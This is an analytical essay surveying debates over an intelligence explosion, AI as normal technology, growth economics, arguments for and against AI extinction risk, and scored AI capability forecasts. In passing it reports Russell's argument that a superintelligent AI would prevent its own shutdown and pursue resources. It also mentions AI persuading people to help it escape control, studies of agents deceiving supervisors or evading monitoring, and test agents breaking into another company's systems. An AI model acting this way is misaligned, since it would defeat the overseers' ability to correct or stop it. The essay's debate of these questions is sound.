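Faster research would not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate how a feedback loop can fizzle out with the Xerox 914 photocopier, launched in 1959. It presumably helped Xerox's engineers design better photocopiers, but it did not set off runaway improvement. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort must at least double the performance of the software. If AI researchers double the performance of their successors, but those successors achieve only a 50 percent gain, progress slows from the start. MacAskill and Moorhouse think sustained acceleration is about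 as likely as not. Ho and Whitfill, two researchers at Epoch AI, warn that the data behind such estimates are less reliable than most people realize.

### Greater cognitive ability brings greater power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the focus on intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades and under human direction. They argue that power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, is what matters for society. A modern army, for example, would defeat the most brilliant general of antiquity because of its greater power, even if its officers were no cleverer.

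Kelly had earlier criticized "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and a biologist who studies how cells age has to wait for cells to age. Simulations are of limited help because, as Kelly points out, they run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and someone then has to check against the real thing that the omission didn't matter.

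MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments would slow AI down but expect it to find ways around many of them. AI could reanalyze old data, spend the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on choosing the most informative experiment, and direct people, and later robots, to carry it out. They calculate that a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in less than six months if it replaced a worker paid $50,000 a year and worked about five times as many hours. If so, investors would build robots as fast as factories allowed. But the calculation assumes a robot that can do the job, and in 2025 they compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person".

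Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence would give AI much advantage over people in politics. Chance strongly influences events such as elections, which limits how accurate any forecaster can be, and they think people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

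The AI Futures Project agrees that accuracy has a limit but sees no reason to think the current human record is that limit. It suggests that an observer in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did better, and the forecasting platform Metaculus found ways of combining many people's forecasts that did better still. The project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example, where there may not be much room left for improvement. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, argues that events have already falsified both of their predictions or soon will. By the summer of 2026, AI could forecast about as well as teams of professionals, which is not yet enough to refute their prediction about forecasting.

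Another reply, from the AI Futures Project, is that even if AI never became wiser than the wisest people, society would face systems as able as Einstein, Mozart and Machiavelli that run many times faster than people and that companies can copy at will. An intelligence agency with a million first-rate analysts would be powerful even if none of them was better than the best analyst alive. This reply makes the premise much easier to defend, but it does not answer Kelly's point about the collider.

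Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, stress that many limits on AI lie outside the system, in laws, budgets and other people's decisions, so AI could not remove them by improving its own design. In their original essay, they expect people to keep control through auditing and monitoring, much as email providers defend against fraud without forbidding anyone to write emails. The AI Futures Project considers this adequate for weak AI, but thinks the only good defense against an adversary as capable as a national intelligence service is not to have made it an enemy.

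### The change would come faster than institutions can adapt

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how fast technology could advance once AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers together. They use an equation from growth economics,

g = α S^λ A^(−β)

where g is the yearly growth rate of technology, S the amount of research effort, A the level that technology has reached and α a constant. The exponent λ is less than 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is positive because ideas become harder to find as technology advances. They take λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 from estimates for 1930 to 2015. The calculation then runs as follows:

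1. Research effort has grown by about 4 percent a year. If it keeps doing so, technology grows by 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25 percent a year, and a century of this multiplies the level of technology by about 3.5.
2. A century of progress in a decade requires ten times that rate, or 12.5 percent a year.
3. To reach that rate at once, research effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), which is about 21.5.
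4. To stay there while ideas become harder to find, effort has to grow by 40 percent a year, which adds a factor of about 29 over the decade. The total requirement is 21.5 × 29, or roughly 620 times the original effort.
5. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold each year, because algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient and the computing power for running AI doubles. Over ten years that makes 5^10, or about ten million.
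6. Putting this growth into the equation, they find more than 300 years of progress in one decade. (An exact solution gives about 280.)

The supply of research effort in the conservative scenario exceeds the requirement by a factor of about 16,000, so even fairly large errors in the exponents or in the growth of computing would leave the conclusion standing. (The paper later describes this scenario as a ten-billion-fold increase, but its own table gives ten million.)

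The result depends most on the assumption that AI can substitute for human researchers. The equation adds their efforts together in S, which implies that a laboratory short of experimenters could always compensate with more thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse test this assumption in two ways. First, they assume that physical work and equipment account for 30 percent of research and do not grow at all. The required increase in AI effort then rises from about 620-fold to about 7,400-fold, still far below ten million. Second, they assume that the tasks researchers can share out gradually run out, so that each tenfold increase in effort adds only a fixed amount to the rate of progress. Ten million times the effort then yields growth of 19.6 percent a year, not far above the 15 percent they would count as a tenfold speed-up in this version, even before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find.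 They concede that the case is then no longer clear.

Amdahl's law sets an even stricter limit. If a tenth of research stayed at its old speed, no amount of AI effort could make research as a whole more than ten times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress in mathematics, computer science and other fields that need few experiments might be enough to produce a century's worth of progress in a decade, even if medicine stood still. That depends on what one counts as progress, since most patients would not consider advances in mathematics a substitute for a cure.

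People would not speed up along with the research. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a tenfold acceleration would have shortened the Cuban missile crisis to 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that the government would have taken a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within a day. Institutions also often have fixed timetables. The American drug regulator has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and in 2020 it held its meeting on Pfizer's coronavirus vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out.

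Narayanan and Kapoor draw the opposite conclusion from slow institutions. A new technology affects society only when people use it, so in their view slow institutions also slow the technology's effects. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, developing products that use it, and adopting those products. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan gives large language models as an example of an invention and a code editor built on one as a product. Early adopters then use the editor to make simple apps, and habits and organizations adapt last.

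Their evidence comes mainly from fields where mistakes can do serious harm. In about 50 cases where organizations used software to predict people's behavior, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One company's tool for detecting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because engineers could not safely let them learn by trial and error. Although 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

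The AI Futures Project answers that the most cautious users do not determine how fast a technology spreads. Hospitals may have bought few AI tools, but in one study 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without asking the hospital. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. After X's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025, the company took it down only briefly, and millions of people kept asking it questions. The long delay in self-driving cars may reflect how inefficiently AI learned at the time, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months.

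The two sides are partly measuring different things, use of AI and changes in how people work. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with ChatGPT counts as a user but may work much as before. The AI Futures Project's better argument is that its scenario depends on early adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and the companies can use a new model on the day they finish training it. Slow adoption by hospitals would not delay an intelligence explosion inside a company, though it might delay the consequences for everyone else.

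Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against drastic policies based on superintelligence, because they consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. By this they mean that its true probability may be zero and that further research could settle the question, as later measurements did for the asteroid YR4, which astronomers once gave a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. They think nuclear war is different because more observation would probably not settle whether it will happen. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too, and that the two risks differ mainly in degree. It also cites people who dismissed the coronavirus in early 2020 because most feared disasters never happen. The pandemic is only one case and doesn't show that such people are usually wrong, and the AI Futures Project itself mentions the unfounded panic over Halley's Comet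 in 1910. But uncertainty about a danger is a poor reason to act as if it had been ruled out.

### What economists leave out

The economist Tom Cunningham, who has worked at OpenAI, asks in *Taking AGI Literally*, a 2026 draft, what ordinary growth models predict if computers can do everything people can. He includes physical work through robots, which goes beyond most definitions of human-level AI. He starts with 100 million AI workers, each equivalent to one person, and assumes their number doubles every year. In a standard model, where labor accounts for two thirds of production, he says output would grow by a third each year. That figure is too low, because doubling all labor multiplies output by 2^(2/3), a rise of about 59 percent. As investors added machines and buildings, output would come close to doubling every year, until land, energy or minerals ran short.

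According to Cunningham, economists who expect modest growth have mostly left AGI out of their models. They assume that some essential tasks will always need a person and that these tasks will limit overall growth. This may be a reasonable forecast for the next twenty years, but it is a forecast of a world without AGI. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts considered a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. They expected it to add only 1.5 percent to GDP growth between 2025 and 2050, compared with a scenario of slow progress. Cunningham cannot see how AI could be that capable and add so little to growth.

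He also answers the argument from slow adoption. Suppose that the economy takes 20 years to close half the gap between its actual output and the output its technology would allow, and that this potential output doubles every year. After five years, potential output has grown 32-fold, and closing even a small part of the gap has more than doubled actual output. In the long run, actual output settles at 1/21 of potential output and also doubles every year, so slow adoption only delays the boom by about four and a half years.

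This depends on firms closing the same fraction of the gap each year, however wide it becomes. The amount of new technology they absorb would then have to double every year, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. An office that needs a year to get used to one new system may not be able to get used to 32 in a year five years later. Cunningham does show that economists who accept AGI as he defines it cannot take ordinary growth for granted. But anyone who doubts that AGI is coming soon can still expect modest growth, and so far economists have found only limited effects of AI on jobs and output.

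### The 2026 restatement

By November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were putting more weight on how much AI could change society. With the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani, they announced a research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, and described its outlook in four theses. The first is that advanced AI is a transformative technology with broad potential benefits. The second is that how fast people and organizations change will limit AI's effects more than how fast the technology improves. The third is that institutions provide stability but need serious reform. The fourth is that society needs many defenses against AI's risks, of which alignment is only one and resilience is the most neglected.

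Kapoor and colleagues place themselves on a chart with two axes, one for taking AI's potential seriously and one for taking the obstacles seriously. They write that many heads of AI companies, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, accept the potential and ignore the obstacles. In *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi (2026) similarly complain that much writing on AGI treats it as an alkahest, the alchemists' universal solvent, in which human institutions will simply dissolve. Kapoor and colleagues also criticize people who see the obstacles but treat existing professions and rules as fixed.

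Kapoor and colleagues use the example of medicine, where enthusiasts say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases and skeptics answer that clinical trials take years. They agree with the skeptics about the trials but ask how regulators could make them faster, for instance by testing some drugs on computers. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously enough to plan regular tests of it. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in 2025 that they rejected "fast takeoff" and saw no need to look further ahead. The dispute with the AI Futures Project has therefore narrowed, and much of what remains is about how long society's obstacles to change would last.

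Those obstacles slow benefits more reliably than harms. A new drug has to pass a trial before doctors can prescribe it, and a ministry has to buy an AI system before it can rely on one. But AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems without any customer having to adopt them first.

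## Why experts might misjudge the question in either direction

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton believes that AI poses a significant risk of human extinction, while LeCun has long played down the danger. As Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observe in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. Many who share Hinton's fear think their opponents lack imagination, while many who agree with LeCun think the fear comes from an excess of it.

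### Russell's list of dismissals

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell collected his colleagues' arguments for dismissing the danger. He thought some were hardly worth refuting, such as the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, and he answered the others one by one.

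A report by AI100, a long-running study of AI, said that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell replied that the report gave no evidence, and asked what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He compared the claim to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He was right to ask for evidence, but he described the report as ruling out even human-level AI, which the quoted sentence does not do. The word "probably" also allows for undiscovered facts, a possibility that Clarke's failed prophets ruled out.

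Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, argued that superintelligent AI is too far off to worry about, comparing the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell answered that when to start preparing depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the danger arrives. If superintelligence were 30 years away and learning to control it took 40, researchers would already be ten years late. He also thought the comparison was bad, because nobody is trying to overpopulate Mars, whereas companies are spending heavily to make AI more capable. He thought a closer comparison would be planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

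A better objection is that early work may be useless. The computer scientist Michael Littman said in 2015 that designing safety mechanisms for human-level AI was like engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. That was reasonable at the time, but researchers can now experiment on AI agents, even if the results may not hold for superintelligence. Concern about superintelligence also doesn't depend on today's methods. A safety researcher who commented on Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* agreed with him that language models will not lead to superintelligence and that it is not imminent, but strongly disagreed that this was a reason to stop discussing it.

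Russell argued that a superintelligent system would have foreseen any attempt to switch it off and taken steps to prevent it. Even without fearing death, it would know that it could not achieve its objective once it was off. He compared relying on the off switch to trying to beat the Go program AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares". This is convincing about a system that is already far cleverer than its operators, but it leaves open what they could do earlier. Swoboda and colleagues make the same distinction when they discuss the "checkpoints" at which humanity could intervene. They expect little from those that come after superintelligence exists, because it could earn money and persuade people to help it. Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI exterminating them and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential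 risk, though mainly because of malicious use.

LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker both argued that AI will have no urge to dominate unless someone builds it in. Russell answered that self-preservation and acquiring resources are useful steps towards almost any objective, so a system could adopt them without anyone intending it. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) sees no reason why software would make domination its ultimate purpose, but Russell's argument requires only that domination be a useful means. Grba's stronger objection is that Russell extrapolates from programs that optimize a fixed objective. Developers do not write one complete objective into today's language models, so how far Russell's argument applies to them is partly an empirical question.

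Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, attributed fear of AI to ignorance and compared it to weavers' hostility to mechanical looms. Russell called this an ad hominem argument and pointed out that Turing, Wiener, Good and Marvin Minsky had all raised concerns. That refutes the charge of ignorance, but it doesn't show that the danger is real, because the other side can also name eminent experts.

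Mark Zuckerberg said that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars. Russell responded by asking whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity", and added that people who ignore a risk may lose the benefits too. Between 1991 and 2010, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before the Chernobyl accident, though high costs also contributed to the slowdown. Kevin Kelly claimed that "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, yet they survive only because people allow it.

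Russell concluded that the skeptics had failed to explain why superintelligent AI would "necessarily remain under human control". That is a demanding standard, since engineers can't prove that a bridge will necessarily stand. But engineers can produce calculations and the record of similar bridges, and the people Russell quoted offered nothing comparable.

### Biases and professional training

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) try to show that arguments for doubting AI risk are bad and to explain why clever people believe them. They distinguish denialists, who dismiss the danger altogether, from skeptics, who accept that AI poses some risk but doubt its extent and want more research. They sort the arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". Some people think the danger is too distant, or that too little is known about intelligence to prepare for it. Others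 think that another problem should come first, or that superintelligence is impossible.

Some of the skeptical arguments that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy classify as mistakes are not mistaken. One is that a catastrophe requires a long chain of events and will not happen if any link fails. They call this incorrect because AI already does harm. But present harm is not extinction, and the skeptic is right that every extra condition makes a chain less likely. They needed to show that each link is probable or that there are other routes to the same end. They also attribute the lack of urgency to "a lack of education", a charge Etzioni makes against the other side.

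*Human Biases and Remedies in AI Safety and Alignment Contexts* (Davies and Roy-Stang, 2025) describes psychological biases that could distort judgments about advanced AI in either direction.

| Bias | How it could make AI seem safer | How it could make AI seem more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Availability: judging by what comes easily to mind | Nobody can remember a human extinction | Someone has just watched a film about killer robots |
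| Illusory truth: believing what one hears repeatedly | Companies keep advertising that their products are safe | Headlines keep predicting doom |
| Base-rate neglect: giving too little weight to how often something happens | A famous success hides a known rate of failure | A forecaster forgets how many similar projects came to nothing |

Psychologists have identified more than 200 biases, so a critic can find one to fit almost any opinion. Davies and Roy-Stang chose biases that seemed relevant, and they propose experiments to test whether these affect thinking about AI as predicted. Until someone runs those experiments, the explanations are hypotheses. Some of the biases seem to encourage complacency among developers in particular. People tend to like what they see often, an effect supported by a review of 208 experiments, and they tend to think accidents will happen to somebody else. An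 engineer who works with a model every day may trust it more than its test results justify.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a more specific accusation, that economics courses make people worse at thinking about future AI. By AGI he means a system that could found and run companies, do research, and learn to operate unfamiliar robots. He thinks economics textbooks mislead students about it in four ways:

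1. They divide the means of production into labor and capital. Students put AI under capital with the injection-molding machines, although no injection-molding machine has ever started a company.
2. They teach students to expect markets to settle down. Extra workers need not push wages down permanently, because there is always more useful work to do. Making more of a product usually makes it cheaper. AGI would combine both properties, so each generation of AI workers could pay for a larger and cheaper one.
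3. They treat growth in GDP as a measure of change. A cheap technology could turn the world upside down and barely affect GDP.
4. They concentrate on trades that benefit both sides. A sufficiently strong party may gain more by killing the other and taking its property.

The argument about markets is overstated, because supply can equal demand at every moment in a market that is growing explosively, and economists have models of growth. The argument about trade is more serious. Trade depends on someone enforcing property rights, and part of the dispute is whether anyone could enforce them against superintelligent AI.

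Byrnes bases his claim that economics courses are to blame on conversations and on public remarks by well-known economists. He complains, for example, that Daron Acemoglu's ten-year forecast rests on an unstated assumption that no new kind of AI will appear. Some economists replied that they recognized their colleagues in the description. Another critic objected that most academics, whatever their field, doubt that superintelligence is near. Byrnes conceded that other professions have similar blind spots, and that soldiers, for instance, tend to see AGI as another weapon. To find out whether studying economics worsens the blind spot, researchers would have to question students before and after the course.

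### Brooks and Cegłowski on overactive imaginations

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought most of the errors went the other way. His essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, which *MIT Technology Review* ran in October 2017, lists these:

1. Overestimating and underestimating. People expect too much of a technology in the short run and too little in the long run, a rule known as Amara's law.
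2. Imagining magic. If nobody knows the limits of a future technology, nobody can refute any claim about it.
3. Confusing performance with competence. A person who can caption a photograph of a frisbee game also knows that frisbees are not food. A program that writes the same caption may not.
4. Using "suitcase words". "Learning" covers many different things, so a program that learns chess sounds as if it could learn anything.
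5. Assuming exponential growth. A quantity that has doubled every year may stop doing so.
6. Believing Hollywood scenarios. Films put one astonishing machine into a world that has otherwise stayed the same.
7. Overestimating the speed of deployment. In *My Dated Predictions* (2018), Brooks noted that adoption takes much longer than people expect after a successful demonstration.

Inverse, a science and technology site, illustrated the error of treating unfamiliar technology as magic by imagining Johannes Gutenberg looking at a Kindle. He would be amazed that the words changed without a printing press, but would not know that the battery could run out.

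The subtitle of Brooks's essay lists "limited imagination" among the mistakes, and he partly accuses people who worry about superintelligence of it. He argues that they, like Hollywood, picture a superintelligence without picturing the many weaker systems that would come before it or what society would learn from them. But Amara's law gives the worriers some support, since it predicts that people will underestimate AI in the long run.

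Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) quotes Brooks's conclusion that such errors lead people to fear things that will not happen, such as AI with alien values that tries to destroy us. That doesn't follow, because a list of ways forecasts go wrong cannot show that a particular forecast is wrong. His one direct argument, which Russell quotes, was that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would have to understand the trouble it was causing people. Russell replied that it might understand the trouble and not care, because nobody had included it in the program's goals.

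Their disagreement depends on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. The Deep Dish, a blog whose author used to believe in AI doom, rejects the thesis using the physicist David Deutsch's argument that a mind that can create new explanations will also work out better moral ones. The author admits that humans have been working on morality for millennia and still run factory farms, so an AI that would eventually become wise could do a lot of damage first.

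Maciej Cegłowski raised several objections to fears of superintelligent AI in his 2016 Idle Words talk. He said that Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat a population of emus in the 1930s. His cleverest roommate, he added, had no wish to conquer anything and mostly played World of Warcraft. These examples support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that intelligence is not the same as power. But people do get cats into carriers, using gloves and food, and they have driven many bird species to extinction. And many systems could lack ambition, like the roommate, without removing a danger that requires only one ambitious system.

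One of his objections is that programmers cannot even build a secure webcam, so they are unlikely to write a moral code that survives thousands of rounds of self-improvement. If that is true, it weakens his case, because it is a good reason to fear superintelligence unless the same incompetence prevents anyone from building it.

Cegłowski also asked his audience to set the arguments aside and look at the people making them. In his example, visitors in strange robes come to the door and make an irrefutable case that a UFO will arrive in two years. Someone taking the "inside view" examines their case, while someone taking the "outside view" notices that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and closes the door. The outside view is sensible for people who know, as Cegłowski said of himself, that a clever person can persuade them of almost anything. But it means judging an idea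 by who holds it. In 1933 it would have favored Lord Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power, over Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee who correctly thought neutrons could sustain a nuclear chain reaction.

In 2016, Maciej Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", meaning that it was fun to think about and impossible to test by experiment. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* repeated the line in June 2026. The comparison was more accurate in 2016 than it is now, because researchers can now test whether AI agents deceive their supervisors or evade monitoring.

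### When "if" becomes "when"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann described a subtler way of imagining too much. In what he called "speculative ethics", a writer starts with a possibility, then treats it as fact and demands action. For example, a writer might move from "If a machine became superintelligent, it could disable its off switch" to "We must therefore decide now what to do when machines disable their off switches", which treats the condition as settled. Nordmann called this a "radical foreshortening of the conditional".

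Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) apply his criticism to AI in *AI Going Rogue?*, a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk. They found many bold claims with little support, and little interest in infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. One paper they quote divides the future into two periods, separated by "the moment when AI entities would acquire self-consciousness". Its author mentions that people dispute whether this will ever happen, but the scheme leaves out any future in which it does not.

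The review does less damage to the best arguments for concern. Bareis and colleagues searched two databases of academic papers in September 2024, and they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. The weakness of a paper about sentient machines is little evidence against Russell's argument, which does not require machines to be conscious. It is also reasonable to act on an "if", as people do when they buy fire insurance without believing that their houses will burn down. The mistake is to ignore how likely the outcome is, and people make it about benefits too, for instance when they justify building superintelligence by the diseases it will cure.

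### Did the AI industry invent the danger?

In his *Prospect* essay of October 2026, Ball argues that warnings about AI persuade people because of who makes them. He was writing after Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher, left Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Ball was dismayed that journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best, and he wants to challenge the framing rather than the probabilities. He says AI companies have exploited a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and a public culture that is poor at questioning technologists. He thinks they have encouraged a myth of brilliant men whose creations no one else can understand, and have presented technical progress as a law of nature.

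The linguist Emily Bender, whom Ball quotes, similarly describes the term "artificial intelligence" as marketing from the start. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) says it was chosen in the 1950s to appeal to a funder and to distance the work from Wiener's cybernetics. She argues that scientists who use the term also benefit from their audience's familiarity with science fiction.

Ball is right that building a system doesn't make someone an authority on its effects on society. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he goes further and says that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. But the industry did not invent the idea that AI could escape human control. Turing, Wiener and Good discussed it before the industry existed, and Ball himself mentions Bostrom's 2014 book and Hinton's departure from Google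 to speak more freely. Companies may well have spread the idea and profited from it, but that doesn't mean they imposed it.

### The distraction argument

Many critics of the AI industry think talk of extinction does harm whether or not anyone believes it. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) warns that the threat misdirects both opposition and regulation. Cegłowski complained, in a passage reproduced by Boing Boing (2016), that anyone who thinks trillions of future lives depend on AI will find it irrational to work on malaria, war or the poverty around Silicon Valley.

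Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from newspaper articles, blog posts and interviews:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI. It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they call for self-regulation. It lets AI companies turn public discussion towards the future. And it leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet.
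2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
3. Therefore it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues find little support for them. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply, and probably explains the growth in worry too. Executives' money already gave them influence. Companies also have to deal with present problems, as when Google took down an image generator that produced historically inaccurate pictures. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar harms in 2024 and vetoed the one about catastrophic risk.

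They also doubt that attention to one danger must reduce attention to another, and cite evidence that interest in AI ethics grew or held steady while fear of extinction spread. This is the weakest part of their case, because interest might have grown even more without the competition. They admit some trade-offs. Removing bias from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent a takeover. Their evidence also predates the much greater alarm of September 2026. Even then, some writers on the left did not see fear of extinction as a distraction. Futrelle (2026) concluded in the *Nation* article *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that people should be afraid and governments should regulate aggressively.

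The argument is about the effects of discussing a risk, so superintelligence could still be dangerous even if the argument is entirely sound. Similarly, if a fire alarm forces a hospital to evacuate during surgery, the disruption does not prove that there is no fire.

### Motives and money

C. S. Lewis invented a character, Ezekiel Bulver, who assumed his opponents were wrong instead of showing it, then explained how they had become so silly. The Deep Dish expresses its author's embarrassment at fellow skeptics who do this to people worried about AI, for instance by saying that programmers have reinvented religion. People on the worried side do it too. Russell suspected that the AI100 report owed more to tribalism than to evidence, though he looked for its evidence first.

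Financial motives are a popular explanation because so much money is involved. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that a technology powerful enough to kill everyone also looks worth an enormous investment. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, likewise sees predictions of doom as helping the industry raise capital. An institute that studies extinction also has a financial motive to keep its donors worried.

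A company that wants to sell AI to hospitals and avoid regulation has good reason to sound reassuring. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy executives typically played down the risks of their products. They also cite whistleblowers who alleged in 2024 that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators, which would be hard to square with the idea that AI companies exaggerate the danger to promote their products. Wealth is also an unreliable guide to someone's position. Bareis and colleagues write that the investor Marc Andreessen's political connections helped bring existential risk to the center of American policy, but Andreessen is one of the best-known people to ridicule it.

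An expert's motives matter when readers have to take a claim on trust. Outsiders cannot recalculate Hubinger's 10 percent estimate, so it is fair to ask what someone in that job would be inclined to believe. Readers can, however, check each step of Russell's argument about the off switch without knowing who pays him, and the same is true of the paper by Swoboda and colleagues. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote it, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. That is a good reason to read the paper carefully, but it does not change facts such as what Newsom signed.

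Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book, once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari notes that a serial doom-monger can still be right. The failed prediction is a reason to distrust Yudkowsky's dates, but it doesn't show whether people could control a superintelligent system.

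## How past forecasts about AI compare with what happened

Yudkowsky's wrong date for nanotechnology was one person's mistake, and a critic could as easily find one by somebody on the other side. Forecasts that many people made and that were later scored are better evidence about whether experts underestimate AI. In these, forecasters often underestimated what AI would soon be able to do. Far fewer forecasts of AI's effects on society have been scored, and some famous predictions that AI would soon replace workers were much too bold.

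### Capability forecasts that were too low

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. He recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy, and offered $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. One of the benchmarks was MATH, a set of math contest problems that his research group had published. The best model at the time solved 6.9 percent of them. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares the first year's forecasts with the results.

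| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognizing images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The results for MATH and MMLU were at the upper edge of the ranges the forecasters gave. They had not expected AI to pass 50 percent on MATH until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was too soon.

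The forecasters were a little unlucky, because Google released Minerva, the model that scored 50.3 percent, on the day the forecasts came due. Hypermind's software also limited how widely they could spread their probabilities. But Steinhardt had commissioned a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, whose members had no such limit. They gave about a 75 percent chance that AI would still be below 50.3 percent in 2026.

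Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse, though he had no recorded forecasts to prove it. When his group published the MATH dataset, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were far beyond any model's ability.

A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that the best score on LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, had risen from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year of the benchmark's publication. Forecasters who had looked up a few such cases in 2021 would have given a higher probability to a large jump. It is therefore fairer than usual to criticize them for underestimating progress, although the reader admitted to thinking of this comparison only in hindsight.

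The forecasts for the second year were better. Steinhardt added his own, and the best MATH score by June 2023, 69.6 percent, was near the middle of his range. He reported in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that Metaculus forecasters did about as well as he did, while Hypermind's again badly underestimated MMLU. He also changed his mind about AI experts, who now seemed to forecast better than generalists. He had judged them the year before by hallway remarks, and he thought they took more care when they had to write down numbers.

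A larger test began in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament, held from June to October of that year, that brought together superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity. The 169 participants earned rewards for persuading one another as well as for being right. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. In the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the results on AI stand out. These are the probabilities that the two groups had given to what AI went on to achieve:

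| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models raised all four scores, so the superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. Multiplying their probabilities for the four results gives a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all of them would happen, but that calculation assumes the results were independent.

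### Scoring a forecast

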